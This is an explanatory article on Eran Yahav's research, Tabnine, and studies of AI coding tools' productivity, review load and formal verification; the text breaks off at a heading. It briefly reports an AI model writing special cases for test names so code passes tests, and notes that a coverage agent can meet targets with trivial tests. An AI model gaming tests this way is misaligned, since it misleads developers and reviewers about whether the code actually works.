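# Eran Yahav's views on AI coding assistants, trust and software engineering agents

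## Who is Eran Yahav, and how did he come to build AI coding tools?

Eran Yahav is a professor of computer science at the Technion in Haifa, Israel, and a co-founder of Tabnine, one of the first companies to sell an AI tool that writes code. He researches programming languages, specifically how to check and write programs automatically. In interviews as a Tabnine executive, he repeatedly said that AI can already write code and that the hard problem is knowing whether to trust it. By trust he usually means confidence that the code does what somebody asked for. In 2024, in The Stack Overflow Podcast's *Even high-quality code can lead to tech debt*, he compared the first generation of AI coding tools to a dog playing the piano. People were so impressed to see it done at all that few asked whether the code was what they needed.

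The tools Yahav discusses are built on large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from large amounts of text and code to predict what comes next, and so can write both. A coding assistant uses an LLM to suggest, explain or edit code while a person directs each step. A coding agent takes on a longer task, such as writing all the tests that a project lacks, and plans and carries out the steps with less direction. Yahav told Software Engineering Radio in April 2025 that he sees the two as lying on a continuum of autonomy. With either, somebody has to state what the program should do. This statement, called the specification, may be a prompt, a ticket in an issue tracker, a test or a mathematical formula.

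### From checking programs to writing them

Yahav started out writing computer games as a teenager. According to his Technion biography, he took his first degree at the Technion in 1996 and his doctorate at Tel Aviv University in 2005, and from 2004 to 2010 he was on the research staff of IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center. (The Stack Overflow Podcast introduced him as a former researcher on IBM Watson, the question-answering system, which is probably a confusion with the name of the laboratory.)

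Yahav's early work was in program analysis, which automatically derives facts about how a program behaves. Static analysis does this without running the program. The most ambitious form of this work is formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a program meets a formal specification. Yahav worked on the hard case of concurrent software, in which several threads of work run at once and may interfere with one another. One of the earliest projects on his Technion homepage, 3VMC, was a tool for verifying concurrent programs with no preset limit on the number of threads.

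Concurrency also gave him a reason to move on to program synthesis, the automatic construction of a program from a specification or from examples. On the homepage he describes Paraglide, a synthesis project with papers from 2006 to 2008, and complains that analysis applies only once the code exists, "at which point it may be broken beyond repair". If an analyser reports that two threads collide over the same data, but the whole design assumed they never would, the report is of limited use, and it would have been better to construct the program correctly in the first place. The argument is stronger for concurrent code, where mistakes are built into the design, than for much everyday software, which is easier to fix.

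A later project, Saint, combined analysis and synthesis. A verifier works on a simplified model of the program, so a proof can fail either because the program is wrong or because the model is too coarse. The usual response is to refine the model. Saint could also change the program, adding synchronisation to rule out some of the orders in which the threads might run, until the proof succeeded.

In this older kind of synthesis, correctness has an exact meaning. Yahav's example from IBM is a sequential program that someone wants to run on many processors. The sequential version is the specification, and one can prove that the concurrent version computes the same thing. By contrast, a person who asks an LLM for a calculator hasn't said whether it should be scientific or how many buttons it should have. Yahav told the podcast that the human has to decide whether the result satisfies the request.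 His later worry about trust starts from this difference, because with an informal specification there is no longer a proof that the program is correct.

### Learning from other people's code

At the Technion, Yahav turned to public code on the web as a source of examples. He dates his group's first work on code completion to 2012. The problem was that even experienced programmers could spend hours working out how to use a software library. Android's MediaRecorder, for instance, works only if the programmer calls its methods in the right order, and its documentation describes seven internal states.

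Raychev, Vechev and Yahav (2014), in *Code Completion with Statistical Language Models*, treated code completion as a problem of predicting likely sentences. Code editors of the time listed every applicable method alphabetically, and the researchers wanted the most probable one at the top. Their tool, SLANG, first ran a static analysis over code from GitHub and other repositories to extract the sequence of method calls involving each object. Each sequence was treated as a sentence and each call as a word. A language model then learned the probability of each word from the words before it, using only the previous two in the simplest version. A programmer could put a question mark where code was missing, and SLANG filled the hole with the most probable calls that fitted the surrounding program.

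SLANG's top three suggestions included the desired completion in 90% of cases. In the MediaRecorder example, it supplied a call that connected the recorder to a camera, though the training data did not contain that sequence. Program analysis still mattered. When the team trained the model on sequences extracted without it, the tool produced no completion for many examples. Vechev and Yahav later wrote a monograph on statistical systems of this kind, *Programming with "Big Code"* (2016).

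Neural networks came next. Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues (2018), in *code2vec*, which Yahav co-wrote and which appeared at a 2019 conference, gave a network the body of a Java method (a named block of code that usually does one job) and had it predict the name. A good name sums up what the code does, so a network that can find it has presumably captured something of the meaning. The procedure runs as follows:

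1. A parser turns the method into an abstract syntax tree. The inner nodes stand for structures such as loops and conditions, and the leaves hold the actual names and values.
2. The system takes pairs of leaves and records the path between them, up to a common ancestor and down again. For the statement `x = 7;` this yields the triple (x, NameExpr ↑ AssignExpr ↓ IntegerLiteralExpr, 7).
3. Every leaf value and every path has its own vector, a list of 128 numbers that begins as random and that training adjusts. The network joins the three vectors of a triple end to end and compresses them into one vector, *c*.
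4. One more learned vector, *a*, determines how much each triple counts. The weight of a triple is exp(*c*·*a*) divided by the sum of that quantity over all the triples, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. The weighted sum of the triples' vectors is the "code vector", which stands for the whole method.
5. The network compares the code vector with a learned vector for each method name in the training data, and converts the closeness of the match into a probability.

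For a method that loops over some elements and returns true if one of them is the target, the network gave the largest weight to the path from `elements` to `true`, and its first suggestion was `contains`.

The team trained code2vec on 14,162,842 methods and reported a relative improvement of over 75% on previous techniques. The size of the improvement depends heavily on which technique code2vec is compared with. The 75% figure matches a comparison on a sample of 7,454 methods, where code2vec had an F1 score of 59.5 and another neural model 33.9. F1 rewards a prediction for containing the right words and leaving out wrong ones. That model's published results were for names within a single project, an easier task. The improvement was 17%, from 49.9 to 58.4, over the best earlier method, which came from Yahav's own group.

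I find no such caveat needed for a second result, which concerns what the network had learned.

When the team hid the names and values at the leaves, the F1 score fell from 58.4 to 12.3. Hiding the paths instead lowered it only to 40.6. The team had trained the network with both, so a model built without one of them would do less badly than these drops suggest, but code2vec clearly depended on the words programmers had chosen.

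Using datasets of up to 16 million examples, *code2seq* (Alon, Levy and colleagues, 2018) extended the method from a single name to a sequence of words, such as a line of documentation. Yahav compares this to captioning pictures.

In 2025 he described code2vec as something like the first embedder for code (a tool that turns code into vectors) and said it was still very widely used because it is so simple. Researchers still use it, and *EmbeddedKittens* (2026) includes code2vec and code2seq in an evaluation on Scratch, a visual programming language. But newer models have largely replaced them. *Enhancing LLM-based Fault Localization with a Functionality-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework* (2025) notes that both models struggle to capture connections between distant parts of a program and to transfer from one programming language to another. According to *CoRoVA* (2025), many code-search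 tools now get their vectors from an LLM with some extra training, and *Enhancing Neural Code Representation with Additional Context* (2025) treats LLMs as the new paradigm for generating, completing and summarising code.

Alon and colleagues had chosen syntax trees because learning from the plain text of programs often took a prohibitive amount of data. The developers of LLMs collected that data. In hindsight, the 2014 paper, which treated code completion as predicting the next likely words, was closer to what followed than code2vec was.

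### Codota, Tabnine and the sale

Yahav says the company began when he showed some of this research to Dror Weiss, an old friend from military service. Weiss saw that it could generate code for working engineers "and not just in the corridors of academia". They called the company Codota, with Weiss as chief executive and Yahav as chief technology officer (CTO). Calcalist's *Tricentis acquires Israeli AI startup Tabnine* gives the founding year as 2013, while DevClass' *Can you trust AI to test AI-generated code?* gives 2015.

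Tabnine began as a separate Canadian company, which DevClass dates to 2018. Codota bought it in 2019 and took its name in 2021. Yahav believes his company was first to market with AI code completion, around 2018. DevClass places it among the earliest, ahead of GitHub Copilot, which had its first preview in 2021.

Tabnine is not simply a commercial version of code2vec. Its original developer, not Yahav, chose the programming language for its engine. When Software Engineering Radio asked how code2vec and code2seq had influenced Tabnine, Yahav praised the work of his former students but did not name any part of the product that came from either model. He said academic research may achieve 10% more accuracy with ten times the delay or computing cost, which makes sense in a paper but not in industry. Friends at Microsoft Research had once told him that research ends up as at most 20% of a product,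 and his own experience matched this.

The early product could generate perhaps a single function. By April 2025, users were asking for changes across many files in a chat window, and Yahav himself had switched to chat for almost everything, even one-line changes, somewhat against his better judgment. That November, Tabnine launched agents that plan, carry out and check multi-step tasks such as debugging (Tabnine, 2025). Real Python's *Tabnine* describes the result as a platform for companies, with agents that run in the code editor or the terminal.

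Tricentis (2026), a software-testing company in Austin, Texas, announced on 30 July 2026 that it had acquired Tabnine. Tricentis wanted Tabnine's "context engine", which supplies AI agents with knowledge of a customer's own systems. The companies did not disclose the price. Calcalist reports an estimate of tens of millions of dollars, so it is unclear whether investors recovered the $55 million they had put in. Tabnine had laid off 15 of its 80 employees the year before.

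No account of the sale gives Yahav a role at Tricentis. The announcement quotes Weiss as founder and chief executive and does not mention Yahav, although Tabnine (2026) had called him co-CEO only two months earlier. His faculty at the Technion congratulated him on 6 August in *Warm Congratulations to Prof. Eran Yahav on Tabnine’s Acquisition* (2026) but did not mention a new post. Sources also differ on his academic title, which INSAIT's *Prof. Eran Yahav* gives as associate professor and the Technion gives as professor.

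### Professor and executive

Drawing on his experience in both jobs, Yahav told Software Engineering Radio that other academics should try to imagine how people will program ten years from now, because industry is already doing next year's work, "even if you don't read about it in a research paper". His example was prompt engineering for code review, which means finding better instructions for an LLM that checks code. He agreed that the problem is interesting and unsolved, but expected industry to find a solution that works, even if it isn't the most interesting one. Outsiders can hardly check how much companies know but don't publish. His own career gives the advice some support, since the 2014 paper came about four years before the product he remembers bringing to market.

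Tabnine presented itself to large companies as the assistant they could trust, so whenever Yahav argued that trust was the bottleneck, he was also giving them a reason to buy Tabnine. His argument may still be right, and other people's studies can test it. His claims about how well Tabnine performed came from a vendor, so they are weak evidence without outside support.

Most of what he has said about AI coding comes from interviews like this, where he spoke off the cuff and dated things from memory. For instance, he said code2seq came a year after code2vec, but both papers came out in 2018. The models he discussed in early 2025, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, have long since had successors. Software produced the transcript of the Software Engineering Radio interview, and its errors can reverse the meaning. At one point Yahav appears to warn against code that "potentially validates IP",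 where he almost certainly said "violates".

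## When does he think handing code to AI saves work, and do studies agree?

Yahav has a rule for this, which he half-jokingly calls the "fundamental theorem" of generative AI. Handing a task to an AI pays when

*cost of specifying + cost of consuming the result ≪ cost of doing the work by hand*

where ≪ means "is much smaller than". Consuming the result means reading it, testing it and deciding whether to keep it.

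Two examples, with invented times, show how handing code to AI can save work or add to it. An analyst wants a chart of last year's sales by region. Describing it takes 2 minutes and checking the result takes 1, while drawing it by hand would take 40, so using AI saves 37 minutes. An engineer wants a synchronisation protocol, the rules by which concurrent threads take turns with shared data. Describing it takes 20 minutes, and writing it by hand would take 240. But a mistake may show up only when the threads run in one rare order, so checking the AI's version also takes 240 minutes. The total is 260 minutes, 20 more than writing it by hand, even if the AI produces the code instantly.

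The word "much" matters because the AI sometimes fails. Suppose specifying the task takes time S, consuming the AI's result takes C, and doing the job by hand takes H. If the AI succeeds with probability p and the person does the job by hand whenever it fails, trying the AI first takes S + C + (1 − p)H on average. This is less than H only if S + C < pH. If the AI succeeds half the time, specifying and consuming together must take less than half as long as the manual job. This extension isn't Yahav's, and it assumes that the person notices when the AI fails, since an unnoticed failure can do far more harm.

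Yahav later added that an unfavourable sum often means the specification was incomplete because the developer left something important out of the prompt. His remedy is to supply the missing context, which Tabnine sold. The experiments below suggest he has a point, but the addition also makes his rule harder to refute, since one can blame almost any failure on something missing from the prompt. Better context also wouldn't make the synchronisation protocol worth handing to AI, because the engineer would still have to check the first draft, even though it would be more likely to be correct.

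Bowman's *Against Vibes* (2026) contains almost the same rule, reached independently of any product. Bowman, an academic and self-described sceptic, spent eight hours prompting Claude Opus 4.6 to write a program that turns his own notation for grammars into Haskell type definitions. The code passed the tests he had prompted with but was still useless, partly because it contained special cases for names from those tests. He could have written the 300 to 400 lines himself in less time. Another time, he had forgotten the name of a software package and asked an agent to install "that x11 fake gui thing". Finding the package himself would have been tedious, and he could check the one-line command at a glance.

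Bowman also asks whether the process matters as well as the product, which Yahav's rule leaves out. Students implement the factorial function to learn how, not because anyone needs the code. Some of junior engineers' routine work serves the same purpose. On The Stack Overflow Podcast, Yahav proposes changing students' homework so that they judge generated code, because he thinks judgement is becoming the central skill. Bowman considers writing and reading code fundamentally different processes, and says it isn't obvious that people can learn to judge code well without having written a lot of it.

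### English or a formal notation?

How much work it takes to specify a program depends on the language used to specify it. Yahav describes one camp that believes English is becoming the programming language, and another that believes English is too vague and that programmers will still need a precise, formal notation.

He thinks both are right, but about different software. On the podcast he contrasted an application built with React, a popular toolkit for web interfaces, with the software for a nuclear reactor. If the web application looks and behaves as its owner wants, the owner probably doesn't care about the fine details of the code. He would not generate the reactor's code from prompts, because people have to read and maintain it, and perhaps convince a review committee that it does what it should. He also tells an anecdote about Airbus and the price of a line of code. In aviation,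 much of that price goes toward showing that the line is correct, so a tool that only speeds up typing saves little.

Another drawback of English, in his view, is that changing one word of a prompt can change the whole program. In ordinary code a small edit usually has a small effect, and a reviewer can concentrate on the lines that changed. A team that kept only the prompt and regenerated the program after every edit would have to check the whole result each time. That takes a few seconds for a web page but much more work for a large system.

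Even in formal notation, a specification that leaves nothing open may take as long to write as the program itself. Bowman says he can often write his small, dense programs faster than he can describe them in a prompt.

### Do developers save time?

In 2024 Yahav told the podcast that measuring productivity is tricky, but the return on AI assistants was "very obvious to anyone who's used it". METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, later ran a randomised trial directly relevant to this claim, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025).

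Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. The projects were ten years old on average and had more than a million lines of code. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, an AI code editor, with the leading models of the time. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

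So people who have used the tools can't easily tell whether they save work. The trial's results fit Yahav's rule for when handing over code saves work fairly well. Screen recordings showed that with AI the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and reviewing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Any time they saved on typing went into specifying the task and consuming the result. METR's team examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with the code and the AI's failure to use unwritten knowledge about the project, which matches Yahav's point about missing context. The team warned that the trial was too small to treat any single explanation as more than suggestive.

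The tools have improved a lot since then. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

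Becker and colleagues think the true saving is probably larger, because the experiment was losing the people and tasks that AI helps most. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand, and one avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged some developers from taking part.

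METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, compares two models on the task of speeding up a program that gives an AI model extra training. People using Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours of active work as others did in eight with the older Opus 4.6. Because the pilot compares the models only with each other, it doesn't measure how much work AI saves over working without it.

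The biggest gain comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a field study of 802 developers at a software firm whose CTO announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output within a year. The study measured output in pull requests, which are changes that developers propose for the shared code, and covered 196,212 of them from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month before the announcement and 44.3 at the end of that period.

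To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's output with the same person's earlier months and allowed for changes that affected everyone. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by about 50%. The gain was about 12% when a developer started using the tools and grew with use. Two alternative methods gave much smaller effects, neither significant at the 5% level. The company placed no limit on what its developers could spend on AI, so He and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound, not a typical result.

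This study and METR's first trial may be compatible. At the company, developers' output rose by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase was not statistically significant. METR's developers worked in old projects with early-2025 tools.

### The review bottleneck

More pull requests also mean more code to review. Yahav says AI speeds up writing code but not reviewing it, so work piles up for the senior engineers who have to approve it.

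The pile-up appears in data from He and colleagues. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company coped mainly by having people review a smaller share of the work. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers covered 84% by the end, up from 19%. Yahav was right that review would come under pressure, but the company let much of the work skip human review instead of waiting for it.

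It is hard to say what the downsides of this were. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But reversals are a crude measure of quality, and counting them would miss code that works today but that nobody on the team understands.

The bottleneck also exposes a gap in the cost rule, which adds up the work as if one person did it all. In a company, the author of a change does the specifying and a colleague does much of the consuming, so a handover can save the author an hour but take up two hours of the team's time. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reports a survey in which 55% of 299 respondents said they handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took a mean of 1.6 hours a week. The survey's question about how much time respondents' own AI tools saved them did not cover those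 hours.

### Asset or debt?

Yahav asks whether generated code is an asset or technical debt, meaning code that will create extra work for the team later. He told the podcast that even very good code can be debt if it is "not the way that we do stuff around here". If an AI writes an excellent service that duplicates one the company already has, engineers have two to maintain. They can't spot this problem by reading only the new code, so Tabnine's "coaching" checked code against a company's own rules.

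Studies of the longer-term effects disagree. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), He and colleagues found that open-source projects that adopted Cursor sped up in the short term, but their code became more complex in the long term. They also cite a controlled experiment in which developers later had no more trouble extending code written with AI help than extending other code.

To find out which of the two a team is getting, Yahav recommends four measures:

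- first-pass acceptance, the share of changes that reviewers approve without sending them back
- review cycles, the number of rounds a change goes through before approval
- rework, the amount of new code that somebody soon has to redo
- lead time, from the start of work on a change to its delivery

These measures are better than counting lines of code because they reflect some of the effort of consuming it, but they can still mislead. First-pass acceptance rises when overloaded reviewers approve changes without comment, and at the company studied by He and colleagues, the typical reviewer roughly doubled the number of these approvals. Counting review cycles would not have shown a problem either, since AI-written changes there needed no more rounds than others. Lead time would have given a warning, because among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones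 took about 22% longer from first commit (the first saved version) to completion.

Tabnine's acceptance rates, which measure how much of the suggested code developers keep, are much weaker evidence. Yahav himself said on the podcast that companies resort to counts like these when they can't see how fast their teams deliver. An acceptance rate leaves out the time developers spend reading suggestions they reject and fixing ones they keep. It also fully counts lines the developer was about to type anyway.

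*One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites data from GitHub Copilot users in which acceptance rate was the strongest correlate of how productive they thought they were. The developers in METR's first trial thought they were 20% faster, but they were slower.

### Do experts gain more?

Yahav claims that experts gain more from AI than juniors do, because they judge its results faster. In terms of his rule, expertise reduces the effort of consuming those results. But Bowman points out that expertise also reduces the effort of doing the work by hand, which makes the gain from AI smaller.

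In another example with invented numbers, a junior and an expert each need 10 minutes to specify a task. The junior needs 60 minutes to check the result and would need 120 to do the task by hand, so the AI saves the junior 50 minutes. The expert needs 5 minutes to check it and would need 30 by hand, so the AI saves the expert 15. The junior saves more minutes, but the expert saves a larger share of the time the task would take by hand. If the expert could do the task by hand in 15 minutes, the AI would save the expert no time.

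Much of the evidence goes against Yahav. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) describes three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 firm. An AI assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, and less experienced developers gained most. In METR's first trial, AI slowed developers down more on issues they knew better. A study by He and colleagues found gains of 27% for ordinary engineers and 42% for senior ones, which looks like Yahav's pattern, but the differences between grades were not statistically significant. They do cite work by Daniotti and others in which the gains went mostly to experienced developers.

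Part of the confusion is probably that "expert" covers both general skill and familiarity with a particular piece of code. Both make it easier to check the AI's work, but familiarity also makes the manual work quick, and METR's developers knew their code very well. By Yahav's own rule, a skilled engineer in unfamiliar code should gain most, because they can recognise a good answer but would be slow to produce one. People do seem to use agents this way. Respondents in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* described much of their use as work in unfamiliar code or technologies, or on tasks they would otherwise have put off.

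### How much can one hand over now?

Agents can now complete some tasks alone that would take a person several hours, but their success depends heavily on the kind of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that success rates ranged from 25% for writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users, to 79% for monitoring training runs.

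If those rates hold for a task that takes three hours by hand, the condition S + C < pH means that handing over the monitoring saves time when specifying and consuming together take less than about two hours and twenty minutes. For the inference code, the limit is roughly 45 minutes, which careful checking could easily use up. The rates come from tasks that people chose to give to an agent, so they would probably be lower for research work as a whole.

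The rule fits longer tasks less well. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention. Yahav's rule assumes one specification at the start and one result at the end, so it doesn't account for the burden of interruptions in between.

Yahav's rule also leaves out the price of the AI. In 2024 he told the podcast that an assistant cost less than an office's coffee or peanut budget. At the company He and colleagues studied, spending on one tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. The median researcher at OpenAI now uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Bowman counts computing as part of the cost of specifying, and Yahav's rule would now have to include it too.

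## How does he think software written by AI agents can be trusted?

Yahav's answer starts with how much work a person delegates to AI at once, which he described as a scale on Software Engineering Radio in April 2025. At the low end, the AI completes a line of code, which he calls micro-delegation. The programmer doesn't have to specify anything, because the surrounding code is the specification, and can check the result at a glance. At the high end, someone describes a whole application in one paragraph of English and asks the AI to come back when it's finished. The result may be 30,000 lines of code, which nobody will review.

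Reading them wouldn't be enough anyway. One paragraph, like the request for a calculator, leaves most decisions open, so a reviewer has nothing to compare much of the code with.

### How his view of agents changed

In Data Engineering Podcast's *Enhancing The Abilities Of Software Engineers With Generative AI At Tabnine* (November 2023), Yahav said the natural unit to delegate to AI was a method or a class, because a person can look at that much code and say whether it does what they want. Models could already write more, but he doubted that anyone wanted to review even 2,000 lines at once. He also thought that reasoning about architecture, or about why a business does things a certain way, was beyond the AI for now, or at least hard to explain to it. A month later, in his conference keynote *Towards AI-Driven Software Development* (2023), he treated agents as an open question, asking how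 development would change once they could handle some tasks.

By April 2025 assistants could change tens of files consistently, so that the project still compiled and ran. Yahav found this surprising and said it had become possible only in the past year or so. He said that refactoring a whole system, or restructuring its code without changing what it does, was "not quite there yet". In 2026 he told Pulse 2.0, in *Interview With Co-CEO & CTO Eran Yahav*, that coding tools had moved from mostly keeping a human in the loop to various levels of autonomy. He said context, not capability, was now holding companies back. He had raised his estimate of what agents can do a good deal, but his main worry, how anyone can be confident in the result, stayed much the same.

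Since at least 2025 he has also predicted that every engineer will become a team lead, directing AI engineers with different specialities. In an undated post on his Technion site about the keynote, he says this takes skills such as breaking work into tasks and knowing when to step in. He adds that developers start with low-risk work such as documentation and move on to logic and architecture as their trust grows.

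This is how a lead gets to know a junior engineer, but it may not work as well with an AI. In *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers*, Aleti, Ray and colleagues (2026) distinguish trust, a person's decision to rely on a system, from trustworthiness, the properties that would justify that decision. An agent's good record on documentation makes a developer more comfortable, but it is weak evidence of how the agent will handle payments. In the opinion piece *Agentic AI Software Engineer*, Roychoudhury, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) point out that people accept a colleague's code partly because of the colleague's reputation and because they can go back to that person if it breaks. They argue that AI-written code needs more testing and analysis until AI engineers are commonplace.

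### The first hundred employees

The trust Yahav usually discusses could be called functional trust, since it concerns what the code does. His example on Software Engineering Radio is a request for code that fetches all employee records from a database. Many systems return long lists in pages of, say, 100 entries, and a program has to request each page. If the generated code requests only the first page, it returns only the first 100 employees. It runs without an error and returns real records, and it would be correct at a company with 80 employees. He also imagines a company that keeps its employee records in three tables, where the AI reads only one.

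The two mistakes need different remedies. A competent outsider could find the missing pages by testing the code on a long list, but finding the missing tables requires knowing how this company stores its data.

In the Pulse 2.0 interview, he used "trust" more broadly, to include compliance with company standards, security and a guarantee that customers' code never leaves their own environment. Tabnine sold all of these. An agent could meet all these requirements and still make the mistake of returning only a hundred employees.

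### Knowledge of the company

For mistakes like the missing tables, Yahav's remedy is organisational context. He calls an LLM an "ignorant genius", able to do a great many things but unaware of the company it is working for. A company's best engineer knows which service depends on which database, and which module nobody should ever upgrade because something else would break. Tabnine built its context engine to supply this knowledge, and Yahav described its main ingredients to Software Engineering Radio:

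- Syntax trees, which code2vec also used, give the structure of each file.
- A dependence graph links each use of a function, variable or class to the place that defines it.
- Signatures record what each library function takes and returns. The engine has to work these out even when it has only the compiled library, as often happens in Java.
- Vector search finds the pieces of code whose vectors are closest to that of a request.

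He pictures the dependences as extra edges between the points of the vector search. He told The Stack Overflow Podcast that the engine first used similarity alone and that Tabnine added the edges later. They matter because code can be relevant without looking similar. If an engineer changes a function to return prices in cents instead of dollars, an invoicing program that calls it will bill customers a hundred times too much. A search for similar text can miss that program because its text may look nothing like the function's, but the engine can find it by following the edge between the call and the function's definition.

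Yahav's standard illustration is an AI that rebuilds a service the company already has. A ticket asks for a button that updates an employee's details. The company has a small service for this, but an engineer who joined last week doesn't know about it, and a general-purpose chatbot would write what he calls a perfect implementation of a new one. With the context engine, the work could go like this:

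1. Vector search compares the ticket with the company's code and finds the existing service.
2. Dependence edges lead from the service to the programs that already call it, which show how to use it.
3. The signature gives the inputs it needs, perhaps an employee number and a new address.
4. The engine adds all this to the prompt, and the assistant asks whether to use the existing service or build another.

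In April 2025 Yahav described the question in the last step as a direction for the product, not a finished feature. The other steps also depend on the first, and the search may never find a service that has a name like `hr_sync_v2` and no documentation. This is a good reason to follow his advice to give functions more meaningful names and document them better, for future AI as well as future colleagues.

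The figures for how much the engine helps come from its sellers. Mitchell (2026), in *Tricentis acquires Tabnine to boost AI quality context*, reports that Tricentis cited customer results of up to twice the accuracy, up to 80% fewer tokens (the units of text that an LLM reads and writes) and up to 50% faster resolution of complex tasks. These are best-case figures without a baseline or a definition of accuracy, so we can't infer from them what a typical customer gained.

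### Rules that override old code

More context can also make the code worse. Yahav says customers would ask to connect Tabnine to all 30 million lines of their code, then realize that 27 million were legacy code that nobody should imitate. An AI that learns from that code writes more like it, so the company is "generating new legacy". Preferring recent code doesn't fully solve this, because a company's best work may be an older project that everyone should copy.

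He also doesn't think a company can just ask an LLM whether its code is good. He told the podcast that the answer would reflect the average opinion of humanity, not how the company does things. Tabnine's alternative was coaching, in which the system extracts possible rules from the company's code and past reviews, and people approve or reject each one. An architect can also write a rule directly, and it overrides whatever the AI learned from old code. For example, if a project is required to serve its files only from Google Cloud Storage, the review will flag code that serves them from somewhere else, even if that code works.

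People have to approve the rules because the history is full of contradictions. Yahav gives the example of a learned rule against using Kafka, a system for passing messages between programs, at a company where some projects use Kafka.

Rules are best at catching mistakes that somebody has already thought of. A rule that every query must fetch all its pages would catch the bug behind the missing employees, but a company would probably write that rule only after the first such bug. Tabnine (2025) advertised a review agent that checks every line for correctness and security, among other things. Yahav was more modest, at least about security. He told the podcast that coaching stops obvious flaws but doesn't replace the deeper tools that companies run later.

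### Tests without a specification

Tests can find mistakes that no rule covers. In April 2025, Tabnine could look at a project's existing tests, plan the missing ones, let the developer edit the plan and then write the tests. Yahav's team was close to deploying an agent that would keep adding tests until they ran a target share of the code. Yahav still wanted people to supervise the agent, because an agent can reach the target with trivial tests.

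He also conceded a deeper problem, that AI-written tests tend to overfit the existing code. In the employee query example, the AI sets up a database of 250 employees, sees that the code returns 100 of them, and writes a test that expects 100. The test passes, but fails when somebody later fixes the query.

Yahav said that nobody can tell whether the test or the program is wrong "without an additional specification somewhere", and that people outside academia are not keen on writing specifications. A ticket can serve as a rough specification. He said Tabnine could compare an implementation with its ticket and point out, for instance, that a button was missing.

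Roychoudhury and colleagues would derive the tests from the request instead of the code. Their agents would generate both the inputs and the expected outputs from the English requirements, then check the new code against them. If the request is for all employee records and the database has 250 employees, the expected output is 250 records, so the test catches the bug. It would still miss the other two tables if the request didn't mention them. They also want agents to infer what each function is supposed to do, but this runs into Yahav's problem again, because an agent that infers the purpose from faulty code may treat the fault as intended.

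Both approaches use program analysis. Yahav's context engine uses it mainly to inform the LLM before it writes code. Roychoudhury and colleagues want agents to call testing and analysis tools while they work, so that the results give developers a reason to trust the code. They cite AutoCodeRover, an agent that searches syntax trees and locates likely faults, and report that it did better than Devin, an early agent with standard developer tools. Roychoudhury helped create AutoCodeRover, and the comparison was between whole systems, so it can't isolate what the analysis contributed. The argument for checking afterwards doesn't depend on that comparison, because context makes mistakes less likely without showing which results contain them.

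### What proofs leave unproved

The strictest check is formal verification, the field where Yahav's career began. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would make it much cheaper, and said he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. An LLM may write nonsense in a proof, but a small checking program rejects every invalid proof and makes the LLM try again.

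Much of this has since happened. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published in October with the company Theorem, reports that Claude, Anthropic's LLM, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, puts the length of the proofs at 180 million lines, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts it at a billion. Both figures are far more than the 30,000 lines that nobody would review, but the checker verifies these proofs, so a person doesn't have to read them.

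The project didn't need many people to start writing specifications, because it used one that fits almost any program. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds software many generated inputs to check for crashes, so small test programs for them already existed. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that these programs exit normally, without a crash or a memory error, on any input under 64 MB.

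Yahav's employee query could pass the same check, because it returns a hundred records and exits normally. The proofs also don't cover larger inputs, other entry points to the libraries, or a machine that behaves differently from the modelled processor and operating system.

An AI can also write a more precise specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude translate one of the company's software kits into a formal language. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. They call this excellent for finding bugs but say it doesn't yet establish that the code is correct, because a proof covers only its own model and specification. As proofs get easier to produce, they argue, choosing the specification becomes the bottleneck. Their employer sells verification services and benefits from this conclusion, but the employee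 query supports it, because somebody still has to specify that "all employees" means three tables.

### Can one AI check another?

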